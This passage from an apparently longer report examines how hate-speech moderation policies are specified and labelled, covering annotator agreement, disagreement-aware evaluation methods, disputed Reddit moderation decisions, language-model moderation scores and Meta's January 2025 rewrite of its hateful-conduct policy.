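Fleiss' kappa extends the kappa of the first section to more than two annotators. People given the one-sentence definition agreed with each other about as much as people giving their personal opinions, which fits the German result. People given the detailed guidelines agreed far more, even though the tweets were difficult. All of them came from an older dataset in which three annotators had split two to one on each tweet. This is good evidence that people can apply a fuzzy rule consistently if it is written in enough detail.

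The same figures also show that a two-to-one vote is weak evidence for a label. Annotators agreed 74% of the time, but kappa was only 0.20, so chance agreement must have been about 67%. This happens when annotators give one of the two answers about 80% of the time. But the older dataset labeled exactly half of these tweets as hateful, so people giving their own opinion must have mostly contradicted the recorded label on either the hateful half or the other half.

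A kappa of 0.78 doesn't show that annotators applied the guidelines correctly. They may have all made the same mistake, like the annotators in the first section who all passed anything inside quotation marks. Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues (2022) make the same point in *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection*, with an example of three annotators who all say that cats are better than dogs.

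Such guidelines also take a lot of work. Röttger and colleagues mention that the ones a whistleblower leaked from Facebook in 2021 ran to 300 pages. They acknowledge that no guidelines can clearly settle every possible post, so annotators will always have to judge some for themselves.

### Asking about the facts or about the rule

The formula for the religion clause in the previous section has separate predicates for attacking, quoting and condemning. This suggests a cheap way to get labels by asking annotators about each predicate and having a program combine their answers. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested a simpler version of this method and found that the combined answers differ from the verdicts people give when asked about the rule directly.

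The researchers invented four codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code was based on three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, participants judged 2,000 images or short texts, with 20 people judging each item in each of two conditions. In the descriptive condition, participants saw no rule and said only whether each feature was present. The researchers counted a violation whenever a participant marked at least one feature as present. In the normative condition, participants read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then chose the features that justified their answer.

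The descriptive condition produced more violations under all four codes, although the two procedures should logically give the same result. The gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 for clothing and comments. The two conditions gave significantly different labels for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Among the most disputed meals, the figure was 63%. Comments are the closest of the four to moderation, so the effect most relevant to this report is real but fairly small.

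Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because people in the descriptive condition lacked context. They told another group what the judgement was for, for example whether a comment was "respectful", but the gap remained. They also found no significant difference between asking about violating the rule and asking about complying with it, or between asking for the verdict before the features and asking for it after.

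They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when someone might suffer from their decision. That is plausible and fits the German survey, in which people given no definition called far more tweets hate speech than they wanted to ban. But some of the gap may arise because ticking several features gives people more chances to make a mistake than answering a single question about the rule, and one wrong tick is enough to count as a violation. If someone wrongly ticks an absent feature 5% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, they will wrongly tick at least one of three absent features 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³).

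The difference carried over into classifiers. Models trained on the descriptive labels flagged too much when tested against people's direct verdicts. They lost about as much accuracy as they would from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. For comments, replacing a small language model trained on descriptive labels with a larger one improved accuracy by 2.12%, while keeping the small model and switching to normative labels improved it by 5.54%. Both models are long out of date and the comment results were noisy, but a better model can't fix this problem because it would only learn the wrong labels more accurately.

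Balagopalan and colleagues point out that, by this standard, even the question that came with the detailed guidelines was factual. People judged whether a post met the criteria for hate speech, not whether it broke a platform's rule, so the high agreement might not carry over exactly to decisions about removal.

The four invented codes had no exceptions, but the clause about religion exempts posts that condemn an attack they quote. If people tick features too readily, they may also be too ready to say that a post meets this exception. The label computed from their ticks would then be more lenient than their direct verdict, whereas the experiment found it to be stricter.

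### What one label can do for a divided group

Suppose that a share *p* of people would say a post violates the policy, and we pick two of them at random. The chance that the first says "violates" and the second says "does not" is p(1 − p). The reverse is equally likely, so the two disagree with probability

2p(1 − p)

If a share *p* of people choose one of two answers and the remaining 1 − *p* choose the other, a dataset that records a single answer can agree with at most the larger group.

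If 60% of people would label an item "violates" (p = 0.6), two randomly chosen people disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, close to the 0.50 for an even split. Even the best label matches the judgment of only 60% of people. A majority vote among three people comes out as "violates" with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 0.65, so roughly one panel in three would record the opposite label. With 101 annotators, the majority would say "violates" about 98% of the time. Adding annotators makes the label more repeatable, but 40% of people would still disagree with it.

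A dataset contains posts with many different values of *p*, and researchers often publish only an average. This is still enough to set limits. If pairs of annotators disagree at an average rate *D*, the best possible labels satisfy a share of people between

1 − D and (1 + √(1 − 2D)) / 2

The lower value applies when every post is either unanimous or evenly split, and the upper one when every post divides annotators in the same proportion. For the annotators in Röttger and colleagues' experiment who gave their own opinion, *D* was 0.261, so the best possible labels would match between 74% and 85% of their answers. For those given detailed guidelines, the range is 94% to 97%. Even a perfect classifier couldn't do better if it were scored by the share of individual answers it matched.

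### The disagreement deconvolution

The first section gave the limit that Gordon and colleagues computed for a toxicity dataset after filtering out slips and changes of mind. Their filter relies on a person's *primary label*, the answer that person would give most often if they judged the same post attentively many times without remembering their earlier answers. The method, called disagreement deconvolution, has four steps.

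The first is to estimate how often people depart from their primary label. Call this probability *q*. The formula for two people also works for one person who answers twice, so that person's two answers will differ with probability r = 2q(1 − q). Solving for *q* gives

q = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Gordon and colleagues used a toxicity dataset from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. It contains 1.8 million comments with 4 to 10 annotators each, and about 100,000 of the annotations come from people who judged the same comment more than once. People contradict themselves more on contested comments, so the method groups comments by how divided the annotators were and estimates *q* for each group. Where 55% to 60% of annotators gave a particular answer, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes *q* about 0.176.

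The next step is to correct the split. If *s* is the share of people whose primary label is "toxic", the share who actually answer "toxic" is

p = s(1 − q) + (1 − s)q

which rearranges to s = (p − q) / (1 − 2q). Take a comment that 6 out of 10 annotators called toxic. The corrected share is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or about 65%. Random slips pull any split towards 50–50, so removing them makes the majority larger. (Gordon and colleagues give the result for this comment as 54% toxic, 28% non-toxic and 18% discarded, which leaves nearly the same proportions.)

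The method then draws new test labels for each comment from the corrected split, ten per comment in this case, and scores the classifier against all of them. A classifier that calls the example comment toxic gets credit for about two thirds of that comment's labels, whereas it would get full credit on the usual test.

For a model that was popular at the time, ROC AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726. Recall fell from 0.827 to 0.499, while precision barely changed, from 0.527 to 0.514. The model's scores are now only of historical interest, but the limits come from the people who labeled the data and would apply to a new model tested on the same labels.

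The fall was much smaller on questions with clearer answers. After the correction, the majority-vote oracle from the first section matched 99.7% of the labels when the task was to identify which sense of a word a sentence uses, 91.1% when it was to recognise objects in pictures, and only 62.6% when it was to judge the credibility of news articles.

Gordon and colleagues treat the oracle's scores as the highest any classifier could achieve. This is true for accuracy, by the argument about *p* above, but not for their other measures. The real model's recall is 0.499, slightly higher than the oracle's 0.494. A classifier that ranked comments by the share of people who object could also beat the oracle on ROC AUC, because the oracle labels a comment that 55% of people find toxic the same as one that everyone finds toxic.

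The oracle's ROC AUC of 0.73 also depends on how much of the disagreement one attributes to slips. It is 0.697 with no correction and 0.806 with a different estimate of *q*, based on patterns across annotators. Gordon and colleagues checked their method on 577 comments that some people had judged at least three times, which gives a better idea of what those people thought. The correction moved the ROC AUC only about a third of the way towards the figure based on these repeated judgments. The method also counts every departure from someone's primary label as a failure, although a person who keeps changing their mind might accept either decision.

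### Error or opinion

Annotators still disagree after careless mistakes are removed. Röttger and colleagues describe a prescriptive approach, which treats this disagreement as a problem to fix because either the annotators didn't follow the rule or the rule has a gap. They also describe a descriptive approach, which treats it as honest differences of opinion about what is hateful that the data should record. They advise researchers to choose one approach before collecting any labels, because a dataset built without choosing records neither a policy nor a proper survey of opinion.

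The prescriptive approach seems natural for checking a classifier against a written policy, because the platform wants to know whether a post breaks its rule, not how an annotator feels about it. The developers of CoPE, a policy-reading model, even limited themselves to rules on which people agree.

Mitchell Gordon is more sceptical of rewriting the rules. Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021) reports his warning that sharper definitions may only make annotators suppress their real views to give the "right" answer. This is a good objection if the aim is to find out what users think, but annotators applying a policy are supposed to set their own views aside. A platform might reasonably want both kinds of data, because users will judge its decisions by their own opinions rather than by the guidelines.

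Some disagreements don't fit either reading. The annotators who disagreed about the quoted insult followed by "Wow" may share the same values and fully understand the rule. They don't know what the poster meant, and redrafting the rule can't supply that information.

Recent methods are meant to estimate how much of the disagreement in a dataset is real and how much comes from careless labeling. *NUTMEG* (2025) estimates separate answers for different groups of annotators and gives less weight to careless annotators. In tests where the true answers were known, it recovered the minority group's view even as the groups disagreed more often, while methods that estimate a single answer got worse at this. Its estimates of the overall rate of disagreement were less accurate when many labels were careless, especially if the true rate was very low or very high. It overestimated disagreement when real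 disagreement was very rare, which could matter for a random sample of posts, since nobody objects to most of them.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) studies emotion labels, which pose the same problem. It assumes that each annotator sometimes reports a real reaction and sometimes produces noise, and it estimates how often each happens. It warns that without this correction, the entropy of the labels overstates how ambiguous the items are. This affects Young's proposal to estimate the entropy of harm from annotator disagreement, since noise would make harm look more indeterminate than it is. The paper says that a classifier reaches a given percentage of the predictability ceiling only if the claim holds at the cautious end of its estimates. Otherwise, it reports a range.

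### Specifications made out of people

If some disagreement is real, a specification could include it instead of treating a divided group as unanimous. The correct output for a post would be a distribution of labels, such as "60% of people say this violates the policy", and a test would compare the classifier's predicted share with the actual share.

*A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) reduces the distribution to a single disagreement score, which can be written as 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the share of people who chose one of the two labels. A unanimous post scores 0 and an evenly split one scores 1. With p = 0.6 the score is 0.8, and halving it gives the share of dissenters, 40%. The paper uses this score rather than entropy, which is hard to convert into a number of people and barely separates highly contested posts. For p = 0.6 the entropy is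 0.97 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split.

Estimating the share of people who disapprove of a post takes many more labels per post than most datasets have. If the true share is 60%, the standard error with five annotators is about 22 percentage points, so most of the five could easily approve of the post. With 100 annotators, the standard error is about 5 points. Röttger and colleagues cite a study that collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 examples.

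Even if a classifier predicts the 60% exactly, the platform must still leave the post up or take it down, and a large group will dislike the result. Someone has to choose a threshold, as with any classifier's score.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes making the decision with a simulated jury. It uses a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280 annotators, who also gave their gender, race, politics, age and other details. If any rating above zero counts as toxic, the annotators disagreed 35.9% of the time. If that is the rate for pairs of annotators, the formula above implies that the best single labels would satisfy between 64% and 77% of annotators.

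The developer decides the makeup of the jury, for example six women and six men, or four seats for people from the group that a comment is about. A model trained on the individual ratings predicts how each annotator in the dataset would rate the new comment. The system then fills the seats at random with annotators who fit the description, averages their predicted ratings, and repeats this many times with different jurors. The median of these averages is the verdict. The developer can also see how often the juries reached different verdicts, and which change to the jury's makeup would reverse the decision.

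The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The share of non-white people was 2.9 times as high on these juries as among the dataset's annotators, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. Using the moderators' juries changed 14% of the classifier's decisions. On the five-point scale from 0 to 4, the predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives everyone the same prediction.

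A jury of this kind is a specification in a limited sense. Once someone has fixed the seats, the trained model and the sampling procedure, the right answer for every post follows. But the choice of seats can decide the answer. Suppose that 80% of Sikhs and 35% of everyone else would call a post an attack. If Sikhs are a tenth of the users, a jury that mirrors the users has about 40% in favour of removal on average, and the post stays up. If Sikhs hold half the seats instead, the average is about 58% and the post comes down, even though the two juries don't disagree about any fact concerning the post.

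The researchers don't claim to avoid this choice. They argue that developers already make it implicitly when they use majority voting, which favours the largest group among the annotators, and that they should make it openly. For contested posts, an open choice does seem better than an accidental one. But it replaces the question of what "attack" means with the question of whose opinion should count, and people will dispute that as well. If followers of two religions insult each other, for example, both groups will want their members on the jury.

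The jurors are also only predictions of how annotators who have never seen the post would rate it. The method can tolerate large errors about a few jurors, but not an error that affects most of them in the same way. The annotators rated toxicity and never read the clause, so a jury could reproduce their opinions faithfully and still ignore the exception for quoting an attack to condemn it.

### People who write their own rules

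In all these experiments, the person who applied the rule hadn't written it. The trouble persists even when the same person writes the rule, applies it and judges the result, partly because people's ideas change while they work.

People labelling web pages or emails refine the category as they see new examples, so their early and late labels can follow different concepts. Todd Kulesza and colleagues named this problem *concept evolution* in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (2014). A moderator might pass the first joke about fasting as harmless, see thirty more in the same hour, and decide that they amount to mockery of a religion. Unless the moderator relabels the first joke, the dataset will contain both answers. Kulesza and colleagues built a tool that lets people group similar items and later revise their decision about a whole group. In their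 experiments, people labelled more consistently with it than with ordinary labelling.

For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners use a tool that helps people write criteria for a language model's outputs and check those criteria against their own grades. The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but they also learned what their criteria should be by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs the practitioners had happened to see.

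Verification assumes that the specification comes first and the system's behaviour afterwards. Hart's point about lawmakers' indeterminate aims applies here too. A policy team could freeze its criteria and relabel everything, which would make the labels consistent with each other, but the next unfamiliar post might still change the team's mind.

Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, compared three ways of telling a classifier what one wants, with 37 social media users who weren't programmers. Each participant first labelled 100 comments on political YouTube videos according to their own taste, and these labels served as the answer key for that person's filters. Participants then built a filter for unwanted comments with each of three systems, in random order, with 15 minutes for each. One system learned from further examples they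 labelled, another applied rules they wrote, and the third gave their written instructions to a language model.

Written instructions generally produced the best filters and took less time. Precision was similar for all three systems, but the language model identified more of the comments that people wanted to remove. But participants found labelling easiest when they knew what they disliked but couldn't define it, and rules easiest for particular topics or events. They found instructions easiest when their preferences were general and fairly clear.

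With all three methods, people had trouble improving their first attempt. With the language model, precision and recall often stopped rising within the first five minutes. Disagreement between people can't explain this, because each filter only had to satisfy its own author. The study doesn't establish how much of the plateau came from the model's limitations and how much came from participants who couldn't say what they wanted or had changed their minds since labelling the answer key. Newer models have surely improved on the one tested. To fix the remaining mistakes, participants often wrote instructions that resembled keyword rules, or pasted misclassified comments into the written rule as labelled examples.

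## Records of disputed decisions and changing guidelines

Unlike the participants' labels in the experiments above, moderators' decisions remove or restore real posts, and some communities publish records of these decisions. Some platforms also keep old versions of their policies online, so anyone can check whether two labels from different years refer to the same rule.

### Moderators who overrule each other

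Reddit consists of communities called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. A subreddit can publish its moderation log, a list of its moderators' actions. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied five years of logs from 24 subreddits and kept the 4.3 million actions that approved or removed a post or comment. People took 55.9% of these actions and bots took the rest.

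A comment counts as disputed if at least two moderators took conflicting actions on it. For example, a bot called AutoModerator removes a comment because of a word filter, a person approves it, and another person removes it again. A moderator who reverses their own decision doesn't create a dispute.

Disputed cases account for 13.54% of all actions. Alipour and colleagues describe this as one in seven cases, but the share of comments that are disputed must be lower, because each disputed comment has at least two actions. The 578,251 actions in disputed cases can therefore involve at most about 289,000 of the 3.7 million comments, or about 8%.

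In 87% of disputes, a bot acted first and a person last, and in 93% of those the person approved a comment right after the bot removed it. The filters behind these removals were often crude. One removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because the word contains "tren", a string on a list meant to catch discussion of transgender topics. Another removed a comment in which a European jokingly called himself a "europoor".

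The paper also reports that 46% of disputed cases include a bot, which doesn't fit with bots having started 87% of them. The 46% is most likely the share of *actions* in disputed cases that bots took. When a bot removes something and a person then approves it, each takes one action, so the bots' share should be near half.

The log is therefore mainly evidence about keyword filters. Only 7.8% of disputes, or at most 0.6% of all comments, began and ended with people. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, pairs of people giving their own opinion disagreed about 26% of the time, but those tweets were unusually difficult and everyone labelled all of them independently. A Reddit moderator can see that a colleague has already dealt with a comment and usually has no reason to look again. The undisputed comments received only about 1.1 actions each on average, so for most of them we know only that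 nobody objected, not whether a second person would have agreed.

Moderators gave a usable reason for only 594,000 comments. The researchers grouped 29,000 different wordings into 472 clusters and assigned each cluster by hand to a type of rule. They left out comments that moderators had reviewed only as part of a whole thread, which made up almost 40%. Trolling made up almost 10% of the disputed cases but 5% of the undisputed ones. Hate speech (9% of disputed cases), brigading (8%) and harassment (7%) were also overrepresented. Brigading is when users of one subreddit go to another to manipulate its discussions. Formatting rules, such as a minimum comment length, made up almost 11% of the undisputed cases.

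This is roughly what the theoretical arguments predict, because a program can count characters, but whether someone is trolling depends on what they meant. But these figures also depend on the quality of the filters and on moderators' willingness to correct them. In political subreddits, moderators rarely overturned filters that caught words like "idiot", even when the commenter was describing himself ("I'm scrolling comments like an idiot"). A low dispute rate can therefore come from a clear rule or from moderators who put up with a bad filter.

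Researchers also can't tell from the logs which decision was right. Alipour and colleagues count the last action as correct because no one reversed it. They found that moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had served an average of 51 days longer than that colleague, and they interpret this as experts correcting less experienced moderators. That may be true, but 51 days is a small gap among people whose start dates range over more than a decade. Senior moderators may also be more willing to overrule others, or harder to overrule.

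### How language models did on the same cases

To test models, the researchers drew 1,000 cases from each subreddit. Half were disputed, and within each half, equal numbers ended in approval and removal. Six language models received the subreddit's name, description and rules along with the comment, and had to choose "approve" or "remove". The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 for removals and the F1 for approvals. These are the results for three of the models:

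| Model | Undisputed, people only | Undisputed, with a bot | Disputed, people only | Disputed, with a bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

Models did about as well on disputes involving a bot as on undisputed cases that only people had handled, which would make sense if most of these disputes arose from a filter's obvious mistake. Models did worst on disputes between people and on undisputed cases involving a bot. The low scores on undisputed bot cases may come from errors in the records. If a filter wrongly removed a comment and nobody noticed, the recorded answer is wrong, and a model that gives the right answer loses points.

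None of these scores is good. Tossing a coin would give a macro-F1 of about 0.5 on a balanced set. All six models are well behind today's best, but a better model might not help much, because the reason for a decision often isn't in the comment. Alipour and colleagues measured this by training a smaller model on the comments and computing, for each one,

PVI = log₂ p(y | x) − log₂ p(y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the recorded decision with the comment as input, and p(y) is the probability it assigns without the comment. PVI stands for pointwise V-information. A positive value means that the comment raises the probability of the recorded decision, and a negative value means that the comment lowers it.

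In one disputed comment, a user begins "Glad to see we're on our way back up!" and mentions buying during quiet moments at work. Moderators eventually removed the comment, which has a PVI of −2.4. Half the comments in the sample were removed, so p(y) is 0.5, and this PVI means the model gave removal a probability of only about 9%. Nothing in the comment explains the decision, but the moderators may have known something about the thread or the account.

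PVI was lower for disputes between people than for undisputed human decisions. Alipour and colleagues conclude that such cases are inherently harder and that better models may not be enough. The weaker version of Young's theorem applies here to a model that sees only the comment, because no function can recover information its input lacks. But moderators could see the whole thread, so the experiment doesn't establish that these cases would stay hard for a model that could see it too.

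The researchers also estimated how often Llama 70B matched an individual moderator's action in a disputed case. The baseline estimate ranged from 46% to 60% across typical communities. Some of this low agreement is unavoidable, because when two moderators take opposite actions on the same comment, any answer matches exactly one of them.

All 24 subreddits had chosen to publish their logs, and most are political or controversial. Their moderators are volunteers who apply local rules, and the researchers discarded everything after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The data are therefore of limited use for studying paid moderators at a large platform or the filters in use today.

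### Meta's rewrite of January 2025

Labels collected over several years may follow different rules, whereas two moderators who disagree are at least supposed to be applying the same one. Meta lists 25 dated versions of its hate speech policy between May 2018 and February 2024, about one every three months, including eight from 2020. On 7 January 2025, it rewrote the policy and renamed it *Hateful conduct*.

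The policy has two tiers. Tier 1 covers the most severe attacks and also protects immigrants and refugees, while Tier 2 protects only people with characteristics such as religion, race or sex. The old and new texts, which Meta sets side by side in its change log, differ in these ways among others:

| Content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't stand", "I don't like" and similar, about a protected group | Violates Tier 2 | Line deleted |
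| Calling a group thieves | Violates Tier 1 | Violates Tier 2, as "basic criminality" |
| Comparing a group to filth | Violates Tier 1 | Tier 1 line deleted; "dirtiness" is a Tier 2 insult |
| Calling people mentally ill | Violates Tier 2 | Violates Tier 2, unless based on gender or sexual orientation |
| Saying that a group doesn't exist | Violates Tier 1 | Line deleted |
| Calling for exclusion by sex or gender | Violates Tier 2, except for health and support groups | Exception now also covers restrooms, sports and specific schools |
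| Arguing for a group's incarceration | Not named | Violates Tier 2 |

Some of these changes are easy to miss. Both versions prohibit calling a protected group thieves, but the new one moves this prohibition from Tier 1 to Tier 2, where immigrants have no protection. "Immigrants are all thieves" therefore no longer violates the policy, though "Hindus are all thieves" still does. Internal training materials published in The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025) confirm this by marking as "Allow" a post containing the sentence about immigrants. A classifier trained on the old labels would have learned to treat the two sentences alike.

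Nearly all the changes allow more speech. The line on incarceration is an exception, at least in the public text, so some posts that complied with the old policy may violate the new one.

### One post before and after

In December 2024, a 2023 post reading "I can't stand Hindus" would have violated the policy, which listed "I can't stand" as an example of a prohibited expression of hate. A month later, the policy no longer included that example, and according to The Intercept, moderators were told in training materials that such statements "are now considered non-violating and are allowed". The correct label for the same post would have changed from 1 to 0, even though nobody had made a mistake.

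The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, notes in *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) that Meta applies an updated policy to everything on its platforms, however old. A reference label is therefore correct only relative to a version of the policy, and the post's date doesn't determine which version applies. A dataset that doesn't record the version is missing part of the specification.

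Test scores can mislead after a policy change. For example, an old test set might label 100 of 1,000 posts "violates", 15 of which the new policy allows. A classifier that follows the old rule perfectly would score 1.00 for precision and recall on this set, while a retrained one that follows the new rule perfectly would have a recall of only 0.85. A developer who compares them on this set would keep the wrong classifier. With corrected labels, the retrained classifier would score 1.00 on both measures, and the old one's precision would fall to 0.85.

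Adding new labels to the old training data doesn't solve this, because the classifier would then learn from some posts of this kind marked 1 and others marked 0. The same inconsistency arises when a single annotator's criteria drift, but here it occurs across a whole platform.

Meta's own removal totals also can't separate posts that a rule change made permissible from posts that still violate the policy but that nobody reported. According to Information Age's *Meta, TikTok grilled at Antisemitism Royal Commission*, a report on an Australian public inquiry, Meta removed about 5.8 million hate speech items from Facebook in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. In between, Meta had changed the rule and started to rely more on users' reports and less on its own scanning. Benjamin Good, a Meta policy executive, told the inquiry that he didn't know whether the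 switch to reports explained the whole drop.

A Meta spokesman quoted in Japan Today's *Threats to U.S. lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026) said that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025". Prevalence counts only violations of the policy in force, and posts like "I can't stand Hindus" stopped being violations in January of that year. The statement could therefore be accurate even if users saw more of what Meta used to prohibit.

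The same article reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted comments aimed at 100 members of Congress. It found four times as many violent threats in the six months after the change as in the six months before, and racist and gendered abuse also rose. These findings don't contradict the spokesman, because threats fall under a different Meta policy and members of Congress aren't typical targets.

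### What each kind of change requires

Other platforms have revised their rules too. In *Would it stay up?*, Karg collected 29 versions of nine platforms' hate speech rules from 2022 to 2026, leaving out changes that only reworded them. Nine of these are the platforms' first versions, and the other 20 are substantive revisions.

How much relabelling a revision requires depends mostly on whether it loosens or tightens the policy. If the revision only allows more, every post labelled "does not violate" keeps its label, and annotators need to recheck only the violations. If it only prohibits more, the violations keep their labels, and annotators need to recheck the posts that used to comply. At the 2.7% rate of unsafe posts that Majumdar and colleagues found on Bluesky, a random sample of 10,000 posts would have 270 to recheck after a loosening and 9,730 after a tightening. Annotators could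 recheck fewer than 270 if the dataset recorded which line of the policy each violation broke, but binary labels don't include this information.

The effect of a change on a dataset also depends on its cause. New slang usually leaves old labels correct. If an innocent word becomes an insult for Sikhs this year, posts that used it innocently last year are still innocent. But the training data contain no examples of the new use, so the developer has to collect some, retrain, and add new posts to the test set. An event can have the same effect. Before 2020, no dataset could have contained examples for Meta's former policy line about blaming religious groups for spreading the coronavirus.

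Borderline cases, such as a newspaper neutrally quoting an attack on Hindus, reveal gaps in a policy. LinkedIn addressed such cases in November 2025. Naidu (2025) reports in *LinkedIn now allows violating content if it is educational or newsworthy* that the platform now says it may leave up such content after balancing its potential harm against its value to members. It isn't clear whether a particular case prompted the change. To apply the exception to old data, annotators would have to recheck violations that quote or report something. They would also need guidance, because "may" and "balancing" don't specify which posts should stay up. In the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address 'human rights impact'* (2025), the Oversight Board's Carozza concedes that no rule can capture all the ways people use the same word.

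Outside rulings settle disputes about individual posts, and someone then has to decide how far to extend them. The Oversight Board's case on gender identity concerned two videos from 2024. One showed a woman confronting a transgender woman in a university bathroom, and the other showed a transgender girl winning a race. The captions called them a "male student who thinks he's a girl" and a "boy who thinks he's a girl". The Board split over whether, under the old policy, the captions denied the existence of transgender people. The majority thought a denial required a more categorical statement, such as that nobody is transgender. The minority thought the captions dismissed all transgender identities as a delusion. The members had the full context and plenty of time, so their disagreement was about what the rule meant.

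Under the new policy, the majority and the minority agreed that neither post violated the rules on hateful conduct. The rewrite had removed the line they disagreed about, along with a sentence saying that hate speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion", which the minority had used to interpret another line. Deleting a statement of purpose can therefore affect the labels of unclear posts even if every specific prohibition stays the same.

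The Board took nearly eight months to decide the case, from August 2024 to April 2025, and Meta had deleted the line about denying existence by the time the Board interpreted it. The ruling required no relabelling, because both videos stayed up. The Board also recommended that Meta remove the word "transgenderism" from the policy, which wouldn't change any labels either. Meta responded to all four of the Board's recommendations in *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024, updated June 2025) by promising to assess whether they were feasible, and "transgenderism" is still in the policy.

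A post can comply with a platform's policy and still be illegal in one country. Meta, for example, tells users in the European Union that they can file a legal removal request if they think a post violates their country's hate speech laws. Testing whether the platform obeys the law therefore requires separate labels for each country, but the policy labels can stay the same.

Political changes tend to require the most work at once. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited "recent elections" as a reason for the January changes, according to GCN's *Removal of hateful content on Meta dropped 79% following LGBTQ+ policy changes*. Joel Kaplan, the company's policy chief, said it wasn't right that people could say things on television or in Congress but not on Meta's platforms. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studies moderation, told The Intercept that the changes were "open political capture".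 Whatever the motive, many lines changed on the same day while the posts stayed the same, so the old training labels, the classifier and the test set all became out of date together.

Platformer's *Inside Meta's dehumanizing new speech policies for trans people* reports that employees and contractors began to learn what the changes meant in practice two days after the public text changed. No platform seems to have published how long it takes to relabel a dataset after such a change, or what it costs. If two people each spend a minute on every post in a dataset of 100,000, relabelling takes about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. Training the annotators on the new rules and settling their disagreements would add to this.

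Karg uses CoPE, a model that takes a policy as input, to judge the same statement under every version of a platform's rules. To reduce the work of reviewing an old dataset, a developer could run such a model on it under the old and new rules and have people review only the posts whose verdict changes. This would miss posts that the model misreads in the same way under both versions, so someone should also check a random sample of the rest.

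A platform that already uses a model that reads the policy in its prompt can edit the prompt instead of retraining the model. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) points out that the platform can then adapt only as fast as it can write and evaluate the new prompt. Evaluating the prompt still requires test labels that follow the new rule.

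### Public rules and internal guidance

The discussion so far relies on Meta's public page, which The Independent describes as only a summary of much more detailed rules that the company usually keeps secret. A deleted line therefore doesn't necessarily mean that moderators now allow the content. The leak confirmed that they allow "I can't stand Hindus". Confirmation for the deleted line about denying a group's existence came in July 2026, when the Australian inquiry examined a Meta document that, according to GCN, lists "trans people don't exist" among the statements the company allows.

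Sometimes no leak or inquiry settles whether a guideline has changed. In July 2025, LinkedIn deleted "misgendering or deadnaming of transgender individuals" from its examples of hateful content. (Deadnaming means calling a transgender person by a name they no longer use.) Schneider (2025), in *LinkedIn removes hate speech protections for transgender individuals*, concludes that the platform no longer treats these acts as hateful. But the company says that its rules haven't changed (Engadget, *LinkedIn quietly removed references to deadnaming and misgendering*, 2025). The public text before and after the deletion is compatible with either account. Annotators have to recheck every label that relied on the deleted example if Schneider is right, but none if the company is right.

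The public text can also change after the practice does. Before January 2025, Meta's public policy allowed calls for exclusion by gender only from health and support groups, so an outside researcher would have labelled "Transgender women should be banned from women's races" as a violation. But the Oversight Board reports that Meta had already instructed reviewers, in internal guidance, to allow calls for exclusion from sports, so the label would have been wrong by the company's standard. In January, Meta changed the public text to match the guidance, so the researcher would have to change the label even though Meta's own standard for the post had stayed the same.

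Under the old guidance, Meta allowed calls to exclude people from bathrooms only "on escalation", meaning when a post had reached a specialist team. Ordinary reviewers were supposed to remove posts that the specialist team was supposed to leave up. No single label could have been correct for both, so a test set for this rule would have had to record who was deciding.

Some correct labels also depend on who reported the post. Meta's separate policy on bullying prohibits claims about someone's gender identity, but if the target is an adult who isn't a public figure, the rule applies only when that person reports the post. Nine users reported the bathroom video, but the woman in it wasn't one of them, so the post didn't violate this rule. Meta told the Oversight Board that it would have found a violation if she had reported the video herself. Neither a classifier nor an annotator can determine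 from the caption and video alone whether the target reported the post.

Even a full copy of the internal guidance wouldn't be a specification. The training materials that The Intercept obtained rely largely on examples, invented posts marked "Allow" or "Remove", and some of the examples are hard to reconcile. "Japanese are all Yakuza" is allowed, but "Black people are all drug dealers" isn't. Both accuse a protected group of crime, and the public policy lists "basic criminality" among the insults it prohibits. A moderator judging "Italians are all in the mafia" could follow the first example, the second, or the public text.

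One of the examples was also mislabeled. The materials marked as "Allow" a post that used a derogatory word for transgender people beneath a photo of a 17-year-old girl. After The Intercept published the example, a Meta spokesman said the company had meant it to show content to remove. Moderators who learned from it would have agreed with each other and with the official answer but still made the wrong decision.

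## Experiments with models that read the policy text

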